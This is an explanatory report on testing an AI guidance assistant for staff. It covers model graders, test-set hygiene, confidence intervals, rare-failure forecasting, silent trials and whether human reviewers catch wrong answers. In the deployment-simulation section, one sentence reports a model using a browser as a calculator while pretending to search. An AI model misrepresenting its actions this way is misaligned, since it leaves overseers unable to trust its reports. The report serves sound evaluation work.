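Grading by hand is slow, so many teams have a language model compare each answer with the key. On exception questions, the grader's most important job is to notice a missing condition, and Fox and colleagues found that models are bad at this. They took accurate notes of medical consultations, made flawed copies by removing a fact or by adding or altering content, and had a model score both versions against the transcript.

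Across eight sets of instructions, the model scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when the note contained added or altered content, but only 50–63% of the time when it was missing facts. Guessing would give 50%. These graders had no extra time to reason. A model from another family did somewhat better, but it was still much worse at noticing omissions than added or altered content.

The most effective remedy was to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Even the best version flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of accurate notes. Grading guidance answers is easier because the answer key already lists the required conditions. The team can have the grader check them one at a time ("Does the answer say that the later deadline excludes schools in a claiming trust?") and add up the results with ordinary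 software.

Evidence from law exams suggests that a detailed answer key usually helps a model grade. Nagl reports that a sample solution and grading scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with human examiners from 0.31 to 0.60 on one set of German scripts and from 0.58 to 0.91 on another. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so a team has to test its own grader.

Graders can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's legal answers against official ones, and its grades matched people's 88.3% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were over answers that people accepted and the model rejected. As a result, GPT-4o scored 62.1% under the model's grading and 72.0% under people's. The automated measures used to test the impact-assessment assistant also seemed to reject some good answers because they were longer than the expected ones.

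A grader can easily detect an outdated source if it has complete information. When Shah and colleagues gave four models a correct record of which standards had been replaced, each model caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each model caught. In every case, the model could also read the titles, dates and summaries of the cited standard and its replacement.

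| Grader | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

An incomplete record was therefore worse than no record. A warning that the record might omit replacements helped three models catch most of the replaced standards it had caused them to miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards still in force. For a fixed test set, the simplest solution is to put the correct document and version in the answer key, so ordinary software can compare them with the assistant's citation.

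Before relying on a model's grades, the team should have experts grade a sample from every stratum. It should also delete the exception from some correct answers and check that the grader fails them. If the grader passes many of these altered answers, experts need to grade the answers to exception questions themselves.

### Keeping the test set unseen

Developers who can see the test questions will improve the assistant on those questions, even unintentionally. The team should therefore divide the questions into two sets before development starts, one that developers can study freely and one that someone outside the development team holds for the release test.

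Related questions must stay in the same set. If developers correct the answer about Ashgrove, they will probably improve the answer about Birchwood too, so all questions about the grant deadline belong together. Fox and colleagues split their notes by consultation and set aside the hidden portion before optimising their instructions.

Test questions can also leak through the knowledge base. If the team takes questions from an expert inbox that the assistant can search, the assistant may find the expert's original reply. The team should remove those emails from the index, or use only questions that arrived after it built the index. It should also keep test questions out of the worked examples in the assistant's instructions.

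Developers can also overfit a system to its grader. Nagl describes earlier work in which instructions optimised to score well with one strict grader fitted that grader's preferences too closely. If developers use a language-model grader every day, experts or a different model should grade the hidden set.

Shah and colleagues recorded their hypotheses, tests and interpretation of each possible outcome before their main runs. A guidance team can do the same with its answer keys, strata and grading rules, so that nobody adjusts them after seeing the results. If an expert later finds a mistake in an answer key, the team should correct it, record the change and regrade every answer to that question.

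After a hidden test, developers need enough detail to fix problems, such as the number of retrieval misses in each stratum. Once they have seen a question, it belongs in the development set, and the team needs to replace it. The expert inbox can supply replacements as long as staff keep sending questions to it.

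## How many test questions are needed, and what the results show

The precision of a test result depends mostly on how many questions of the relevant kind the test contains. Suppose a team tests its assistant on 500 questions chosen at random from its field, and 50 of them involve an exception. The assistant gets 20 of those 50 wrong and 14 of the other 450.

The assistant's overall error rate is 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9% to 9.4%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The error rate on exceptions is 40%, but with only 50 questions the interval runs from 28% to 54%. The team has a fairly good estimate of the overall rate, but can't tell whether the assistant gets just over a quarter of exceptions wrong or just over half.

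### Calculating the interval

These figures are Wilson intervals. For an observed error rate p on n questions, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formula is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 50, this gives 0.407 ± 0.131.

A simpler and more common formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples approximately follow a normal distribution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model tests in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for tests with thousands of questions but advise against it below a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

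The problem is worse in smaller tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several interval methods on answers marked right or wrong. With 15 questions, a standard interval of this type contained the true rate 72% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it 96% of the time. Most strata in a staff assistant's test will have between 15 and a few hundred questions, so the Wilson interval is the safer default.

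### No failures in 60 questions

The simple formula fails completely when the assistant makes no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width, as if the team had proved that the assistant never fails. The correct limit follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

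(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 60 questions the limit is 3/60, or 5%. An assistant that gets one exception in 20 wrong would still get a perfect score on about one in 22 such tests. The upper limit of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 6%, because the interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

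A team that wants to show an error rate below 1% needs about 300 questions without a single failure. If there is one failure, it needs about 475.

### Testing more exceptions than staff would ask about

In the example, a tenth of all questions are exceptions, so a random test needs ten questions, on average, to include one exception. The table shows how slowly precision improves as the test grows.

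| Exception questions | Random test needed to obtain them | 95% interval if 40% are wrong | Upper limit if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 28–54% | 6% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 31–50% | 3% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 33–48% | 2% |
| 400 | 4,000 | 35–45% | 0.8% |

It is cheaper to include extra exceptions deliberately and correct for this afterwards. As in the selection example, the team weights each stratum's error rate by its expected share of the questions the assistant will receive. The variance of this estimate is:

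variance = sum of (share² × p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the error rate and n is the number of questions in each stratum. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

In the selection example, 53% of the questions that reached the assistant were common and 47% were exceptions. Suppose the team tests 150 of each and finds error rates of about 3% and 40%. The estimate is 0.53 × 3% + 0.47 × 40%, or 20.4%. The variance is:

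- Common questions: 0.53² × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 150 = 0.000054
- Exceptions: 0.47² × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 150 = 0.000353

The total is 0.000408, and its square root is 0.020, so the margin of error is about 4 points either way. If the team had drawn 300 questions at random from its whole field, only about 30 would have been exceptions, and the margin after reweighting would have been about 8 points. The team would have needed about 1,300 random questions to match the precision of the 300 it chose.

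Exceptions account for 87% of the variance, so testing a few more of them would help. Neyman allocation, a standard method from the 1930s, sets the number of questions in each stratum in proportion to its share × √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's error rate. Here it would assign 215 questions to exceptions and 85 to common questions, which would narrow the margin only from 4.0 to 3.6 points. It also requires knowing the error rates in advance. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes estimating the variation within each stratum from a small pilot and adjusting the allocation as results arrive. For most teams, equal numbers of each are good enough and give a usable estimate for common questions.

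If the assistant makes no errors in a stratum, the variance formula gives that stratum a variance of zero, the same weakness the simple interval has. Adding one right and one wrong answer to the stratum before the calculation avoids this, and closely follows the simplest Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

### If the expected mix is wrong

The 4-point margin covers chance variation in the test results, but not mistakes about the share of questions that are exceptions. Since the two error rates differ by 37 points, every 10-point change in that share moves the estimate by 3.7 points.

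| Exceptions' share of questions received | Estimated error rate | Margin from the test alone |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% | ±2.6 points |
| 30% | 14.1% | ±3.0 points |
| 47% | 20.4% | ±4.0 points |
| 60% | 25.2% | ±4.8 points |

In the top row, staff answer only half of the common questions themselves. A team that expected 47% would then estimate an error rate more than twice the true one, and no number of extra test questions would correct the estimate.

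A log of past questions can reduce this uncertainty. If 47 of 100 questions from a representative log involve exceptions, that share has a margin of about 10 percentage points, which widens the margin on the estimated error rate from 4.0 to 5.4 points. Without a log, the team should report the error rate for each stratum and show the overall rate under several plausible mixes. The rates for each stratum remain useful whatever the actual mix, as long as the test questions are about as hard as the ones staff will ask.

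### Repeated runs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The test result therefore varies for two reasons: which questions the team happened to choose, and which answers the model happened to give. For N questions with R runs each:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ R) ÷ N

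Running each question more times reduces only the second term, while adding questions reduces both. How much repetition helps depends on how consistently the model answers each question. In a theoretical example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, running every question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by two-thirds.

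Real models can be much more consistent than that. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. These figures come from one benchmark with a fairly low randomness setting, so an assistant that writes longer, more variable answers might benefit more from repetition.

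It is a serious mistake to count every run as a separate question. Suppose a team runs 50 exception questions five times each and gets 40% of the 250 answers wrong. The effective number of independent questions is:

effective number = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical results. In the programming tests the median ρ was 0.744, which would make 250 answers equivalent to about 63 independent questions. The simple formula would then give a margin of about 12 points, compared with 14 for a single run. Treating all 250 answers as independent would wrongly give a margin of 6 points.

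Repeating each question still has some value because expert-written questions are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate from the programming results that the best number of runs per question is about 0.53 × √(cost of a new question ÷ cost of another answer). If an expert needs an hour to write and check a question and five minutes to grade an answer, the best number is about two. Two or three runs are also enough to estimate how much the answers vary.

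### Several questions about one rule

The same arithmetic applies to questions that share a rule. If the search cannot find the clause about new schools, the assistant will probably fail every question that depends on it, whether the question concerns Birchwood or another new school. The team can learn a lot about that rule from five such questions, but little about the rest of the guidance.

Suppose a test has 150 exception questions, five on each of 30 rules, and ρ is 0.5 within a rule. The effective number is 150 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 50, so the interval is as wide as in the first row of the table. If the assistant always got all five questions on a rule right or all five wrong, the effective number would be 30. In that extreme case, the rule of three would also have to use the number of rules, so 60 correct answers out of 60 on only 12 rules could be consistent with failure on a quarter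 of rules.

Allowing for related questions can greatly increase the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in a score. Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was almost twice as large on a test that translates each mathematics problem into several languages. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests, even the corrected method gave intervals that were too narrow, so they recommend a Bayesian model that directly represents the groups of related questions.

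For the same amount of expert time, a team usually learns more by testing more rules than by writing more question variants for each rule. It still needs matched pairs of questions, like those about Ashgrove and Birchwood, but it should count each pair as one result.

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A release decision depends on generalized accuracy, because the team wants to know how the assistant will handle questions that staff have not asked yet.

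### Failures too rare to observe

Some errors, such as telling a school to repay a grant it was entitled to keep, would be unacceptable even if they occurred once in several thousand questions. An error that rare will probably not appear in a test of 300 questions. Researchers have tried several ways to learn more from a limited test, mostly when testing general chatbots for harmful behaviour.

A question answered safely once may still have a small chance of a bad answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, p, for each test question and look at how it rises among the riskiest ones. They extend the trend by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values of the score −ln(−ln p).

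Suppose the probability p of a bad answer is 1% for the riskiest question in 100 and 3% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 4.6 to 3.5, or by about 24%. If it falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest question in 10,000 would produce a bad answer about 7% of the time.

The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions, mainly requests about dangerous substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used probabilities taken directly from the model. A smaller test sampled at least 100 answers per question and predicted whether the model would fail on the worst question more than half the time. That prediction was correct in 75% of cases.

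A staff assistant would normally need that second, more expensive version. Running 200 questions 100 times each would produce 20,000 answers, so the team would need an automated grader. If the grader wrongly failed 1% of good answers, those errors would outnumber a failure that occurred once in 1,000 answers by about ten to one. The test questions would also have to come from the same mix as future ones, because the study did not examine changes in what people ask.

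Deployment simulation addresses that last problem by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared its predictions with what happened after release.

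When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time on the same categories. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones. But on the study's main measure, the simulation did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that rates would stay the same. It also underestimated how often a web browser would be used as a calculator while pretending to search, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2.

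Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and live systems, not from changes in what users asked. A team that replays old questions should therefore use the same search index, access permissions and instructions as the live assistant. Before a first release, the team has no past assistant conversations to replay, but it can use the expert inbox instead. When the OpenAI team made a similar substitution, using a public set of older chatbot conversations called WildChat, its average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

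A small team can easily replay past questions, since they are already in its inbox. But the sample size still limits what the test can show. If the assistant answers 2,000 past questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The team also has to grade each new answer against the guidance in force when the question arrived, or update the answer key.

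A third approach runs some questions many more times. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two small models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, five times each and then 150 times each in a separate test. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no failure in the first five runs, but 790 of these failed at least once in the next 150. The overall failure rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Five runs were therefore enough to estimate the average failure rate but not to rule out failures on individual prompts. A question that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing all five runs.

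The researchers also trained a program to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked as riskiest contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for the other model, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For Qwen, choosing prompts similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well. The grader agreed with a person on only 80% of a sample of answers, so some of the hidden failures may be grading errors.

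The simple version suits a staff assistant. After running every question a few times, the team can rerun those that resemble the failures, especially questions about the same rule, and have experts read any answer that differs. This finds problems to fix, but the failure rate on these selected questions does not directly measure how often the assistant fails in use.

Newer statistical methods can estimate much rarer failures, but most organisations cannot meet their requirements. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that can estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000, but it needs detailed word probabilities from two versions of a model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's answers, but they use artificial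 prompts and say that their results do not estimate rates in real use.

### A silent trial on live questions

In a silent trial, the assistant answers live questions and the team logs the answers without showing them to staff. Experts reply as usual, so a wrong answer from the assistant does no harm. Software teams call this a shadow deployment, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses.

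*The silent trial* describes a model that predicted obstruction in infants with swollen kidneys. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent-trial data.

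A guidance assistant could have similar trouble with shorter questions, pasted emails or a new version of a form. The trial also measures the mix of questions directly, so the weights rely much less on guesswork. At 20 questions a week, a 15-week trial would collect 300, and about 140 of them would be exceptions in the example. The margin on the overall error rate would be between 4 and 5 percentage points.

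Experts should grade the logged answers without knowing which came from the assistant and which from a colleague. The colleague's answer can be wrong too, so the team needs a way to correct it if the graders find a mistake that a school might act on.

A silent trial doesn't fully show how staff would use the assistant. They may ask it questions that they would not trouble an expert with, and they can't reword a question or ask a follow-up when they don't see the answer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, cites an earlier finding that terms and reporting vary widely and that healthcare has no formal guidance for such trials. A team should therefore decide the trial's length, grading rules and acceptable error rates before it starts.

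### Retesting after a change

Test results describe one version of the system. Companies that host models do not always announce updates, and they retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). The spacecraft-crew test already showed that a model's errors can change within a month even when its name stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day.

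Adding documents can change an assistant's answers even if the model stays the same. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) asked an assistant 400 general-knowledge questions, then expanded the collection it searched to seven times as many parts. Answers from before and after the change differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. But two answers from the same collection also differed 10.9% of the time, so the larger collection accounted for about 10 points. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because newly correct answers largely offset newly wrong ones. On 40 questions, the two answers from before the change agreed, and so did the two from after it, but the later answers differed from the earlier ones. In a second study with 200 trivia questions, this happened on only five.

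For a guidance team, one of those 40 could be the question about Birchwood. The team should therefore run each question at least twice before and after a change, and compare individual answers as well as the average. Rerunning only the questions that seem likely to break is risky. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several possible warning signs, and none worked reliably across models and tasks.

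Testing both versions on the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version gets 60 of 150 exceptions wrong and the new one gets 48 wrong, an improvement of 8 points. If the team treats these as two unrelated tests, the margin of error is 11 points, so the improvement could be chance. But suppose a question-by-question comparison shows that 20 wrong answers became right and 8 right answers became wrong. The margin of error is then about 7 points, which makes a real improvement likely. The team still has to read the eight new errors, since one could be serious enough to stop the update.

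*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of questions and a fresh one. It also suggests tracking how often responses switch between types such as answering, abstaining and referring the user to a person. That measure would show if an assistant started answering the merger question, but not if it changed Birchwood's deadline from 30 June to 31 March, because both responses count as answers.

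When the guidance changes, the team has to update the answer key before running the test. Otherwise, if next year's deadline for new schools moves to 31 May, an assistant that still gives 30 June would pass.

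## Whether expert review catches the wrong answers

Tests before release measure how often the assistant is wrong, but how many of those wrong answers do harm depends on whether a reviewer catches them before anyone acts on them. Organisations often rely on this "human in the loop". In experiments, people given a wrong suggestion often adopt it or fail to correct it, and a missing exception is probably among the hardest errors to notice.

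### Three ways to arrange the review

In the simplest arrangement, the person who asked the question checks the answer. This is quick and cheap, but people tend to ask about things they don't know. dxw lists the ability to recognise inaccurate answers as a condition for using an assistant, and this is hardest with unfamiliar exceptions. An answer that seems relevant is not much more likely to be correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.08 between relevance and correctness, where 0 means no relationship. Some people also skip the check. Demir describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

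In the second arrangement, a supervisor approves each answer before the asker sees it. The supervisor usually knows more than the asker, but has less time per question and may know less about the particular case.

In the third arrangement, an expert uses the assistant only to find passages, then reads them and writes the answer. The expert has no draft to agree with, and the model cannot leave out an exception that appears in the passages. The expert can still be misled if retrieval misses the exception, because five passages that all give the 31 March deadline look like a complete answer. This arrangement saves the least time.

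### Why a dropped exception is hard to see

Suppose the assistant writes, "Schools must apply by 31 March, so Birchwood's application is late," and links to the grant guidance. A reviewer opens the link and sees the quoted rule on the page. The citation is real and the rule is correct, but the answer leaves out a clause about new schools, and nothing in the answer indicates that the clause exists.

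Other errors are easier to catch. A reviewer can catch an invented source by looking for it, and a real but wrong source by reading the quotation, if the assistant provides one. Nava, the company behind a chatbot for benefits advisers in Los Angeles, gives an example in which the chatbot answered a question about one tax credit but quoted a source about a different one. For Birchwood, the quotation would be about the right grant, so it wouldn't reveal the error.

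*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A reviewer who approves the Birchwood answer makes both errors by accepting a wrong conclusion and not searching for exceptions because nothing prompted them to.

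The reviewer can rule out an exception only by reading the rest of the page and any annexes, which may take longer than answering the question unaided. This matters because people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

### Caddy at Citizens Advice

The best-known British example of supervisor approval is Caddy, an assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice on matters such as benefits, debt and housing. Citizens Advice offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed Caddy with i.AI, the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence.

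An adviser helping a client types a question into the office's chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor then approves or rejects the draft and can add comments. According to Caddy's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it, and sees the supervisor's comments if not.

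Citizens Advice ran a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, which Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes. The results cover more than 1,000 calls and include a comparison with a control group, as UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports. The main ones were:

- **Quality.** 80% of responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision.
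- **Speed.** Caddy's answers, including the supervisor's check, usually took about four minutes.
- **Confidence.** Advisers with Caddy were about twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice.
- **Resolution.** They were one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

Advisers reported the last two results themselves, although i.AI's summary page, *Caddy*, presents the last as a fact about resolving issues. Accounts of the time saved differ. Stanford Law School reports that response time fell from ten minutes to four, while *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (Baker, 2025) reports that average call length fell from eight minutes to four.

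i.AI does not appear to have published a full report of the trial. Its article *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) refers readers to a page with "some details" of Caddy's evaluation, and the evaluation reports on its *Site Map* cover two other tools. The summaries call the trial randomised but don't give the number of advisers, how the team assigned them to groups, or any margins of error. They also give no accuracy score against an independent answer key. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that Caddy made advisers faster and more confident, and weak evidence about whether their advice was right.

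Review has since become less strict, at least in published descriptions. In March 2025, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the supervisor "a crucial safeguard" in SCVO's *Building Caddy*, but he also planned to automate responses that were consistently correct. Some advisers had asked to approve low-risk answers themselves. i.AI's later page, *Building better frontline services*, reports that Caddy is in more than 40 offices and describes human checks "when needed". It is hard to decide when a check is needed, because an answer that omits an exception looks like a routine one.

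That page also reports a 90% approval rating for Caddy among advisers. The rating appears to measure their opinion of the tool, so it does not show that the share of acceptable answers rose from 80%.

### What an approval rate measures

Stanford Law School treats the 80% approval rate as accuracy when it writes that Caddy gave correct answers eight times out of ten. That would follow only if supervisors approved every right answer and rejected every wrong one. Each invented example below has 100 drafts and an 80% approval rate.

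| Wrong drafts | Right drafts approved | Wrong drafts approved | Wrong answers among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| 30 | 70 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 12.5% |
| 40 | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 25% |

In the first row, Caddy would be more accurate than its approval rate suggests, because supervisors changed some correct drafts for other reasons, such as tone or missing detail. In the last row, a quarter of the approved answers would be wrong. The approval rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but it does show how much editing the supervisors had to do, which helps in planning their time.

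Approval rates also depend on the task. The Money Advice Trust, a debt advice charity, used an AI tool to draft letters confirming the advice clients received. The charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that just over 45% of more than 500 letters were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed only minimal edits. In live pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians nearly always edited the drafts before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. These messages need the right tone as well as the right facts, so the lower rates don't show that the drafts were less accurate than Caddy's.

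### Caseworkers with a deliberately unreliable chatbot

To measure how many errors people catch, researchers have to know which answers are wrong. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they knew which were wrong and could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

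Even the least accurate chatbots improved caseworkers' scores on average. Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly without suggestions, 57% with suggestions from the least accurate chatbots (right 53–73% of the time), and 76% with suggestions from the most accurate (right 96–100% of the time).

The average does not show the large losses on questions where the chatbot was wrong. The table covers the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers received a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the others, is the chatbot error rate at which the gains from right suggestions equal the losses from wrong ones.

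| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 19% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 44% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 83% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 64% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers would otherwise have answered correctly. On hard questions, few would have been right anyway, so even a chatbot that was usually wrong could help. This supports giving assistants to staff who use them only for questions they cannot answer themselves. But the control group was asked to work without Google, chatbots or other tools. Officers who can search the guidance or ask a colleague would be right more often without an assistant, so the break-even error rates would be lower for them, perhaps much lower.

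Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, and caseworkers did not follow accurate chatbots significantly more often than inaccurate ones. They also spent about as long on each question with suggestions (37 seconds) as without (38 seconds), although they had more to read.

A few of the questions resembled exception questions. For example, older or disabled clients can deduct travel costs for medical appointments, but other adults can't. Caseworkers were less accurate on questions whose answers depended on such facts, with or without a suggestion. If the same holds for guidance staff, reviewers will be least accurate on the questions that the assistant also most often gets wrong.

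Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Even when a chatbot's suggestions were always right, caseworkers answered only 65% of hard questions correctly, which Gosciak and colleagues attribute to a lack of trust. A trial therefore has to count these errors too.

### Doctors with wrong suggestions

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors, who each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

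Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Only half of the cases in the flawed-advice group contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Every participant had taken the training, so it did not remove the problem, but without an untrained group the trial could not test whether it reduced it.

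*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant closer to the kind that guidance staff use, since it retrieved information from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients and could see the assistant in a randomly chosen share of them. The doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

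The assistant also ran in the background when doctors could not see it, so the researchers could separate mistakes doctors copied from it from those they made independently. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The 17-point gap suggests that some doctors copied the error, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Much of the agreement would have happened anyway, because the difficult cases led both doctors and the assistant to the same wrong diagnosis.

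A trial in real clinics gives some evidence that doctors do not simply copy a chatbot's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had support from a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. However, doctors could still have adopted a few errors even though the notes were similar on average, and the comparison did not test how they respond to advice known to be wrong.

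### Whether experience, training and warnings help

Experience helps reviewers catch wrong answers, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. This supports having a senior person review answers. But years of experience made little difference among the SNAP caseworkers, perhaps because they cover too many benefit programmes to become expert in any one easily.

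People who have seen the assistant fail may check its answers more carefully. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of law students in which those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. The survey can't show which caused which, since students who check more will also find more fabrications. Still, showing reviewers real examples of exceptions the assistant left out takes little effort and is worth trying.

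The case for general warnings is weaker. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier studies that found limited evidence that warnings work, and caution that warnings may reduce trust in correct answers. Confidence scores may not help if the questions that are hard for people are also hard for the model. Explanations do not reliably help either, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

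A more specific change seems better for exceptions. The assistant could show the whole section around each quoted rule, with linked annexes, and reviewers could record on the review form which exceptions they had ruled out. This would give them a reason to look for the missing clause. None of these experiments tested this change, so a team would need to test it themselves.

### Measuring the errors that survive review

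The basic calculation is short:

wrong answers after review = error rate × share of wrong answers that reviewers miss

If an assistant gets 40% of exception questions wrong and reviewers miss 60% of those errors, 24% of the answers to those questions are still wrong after review.

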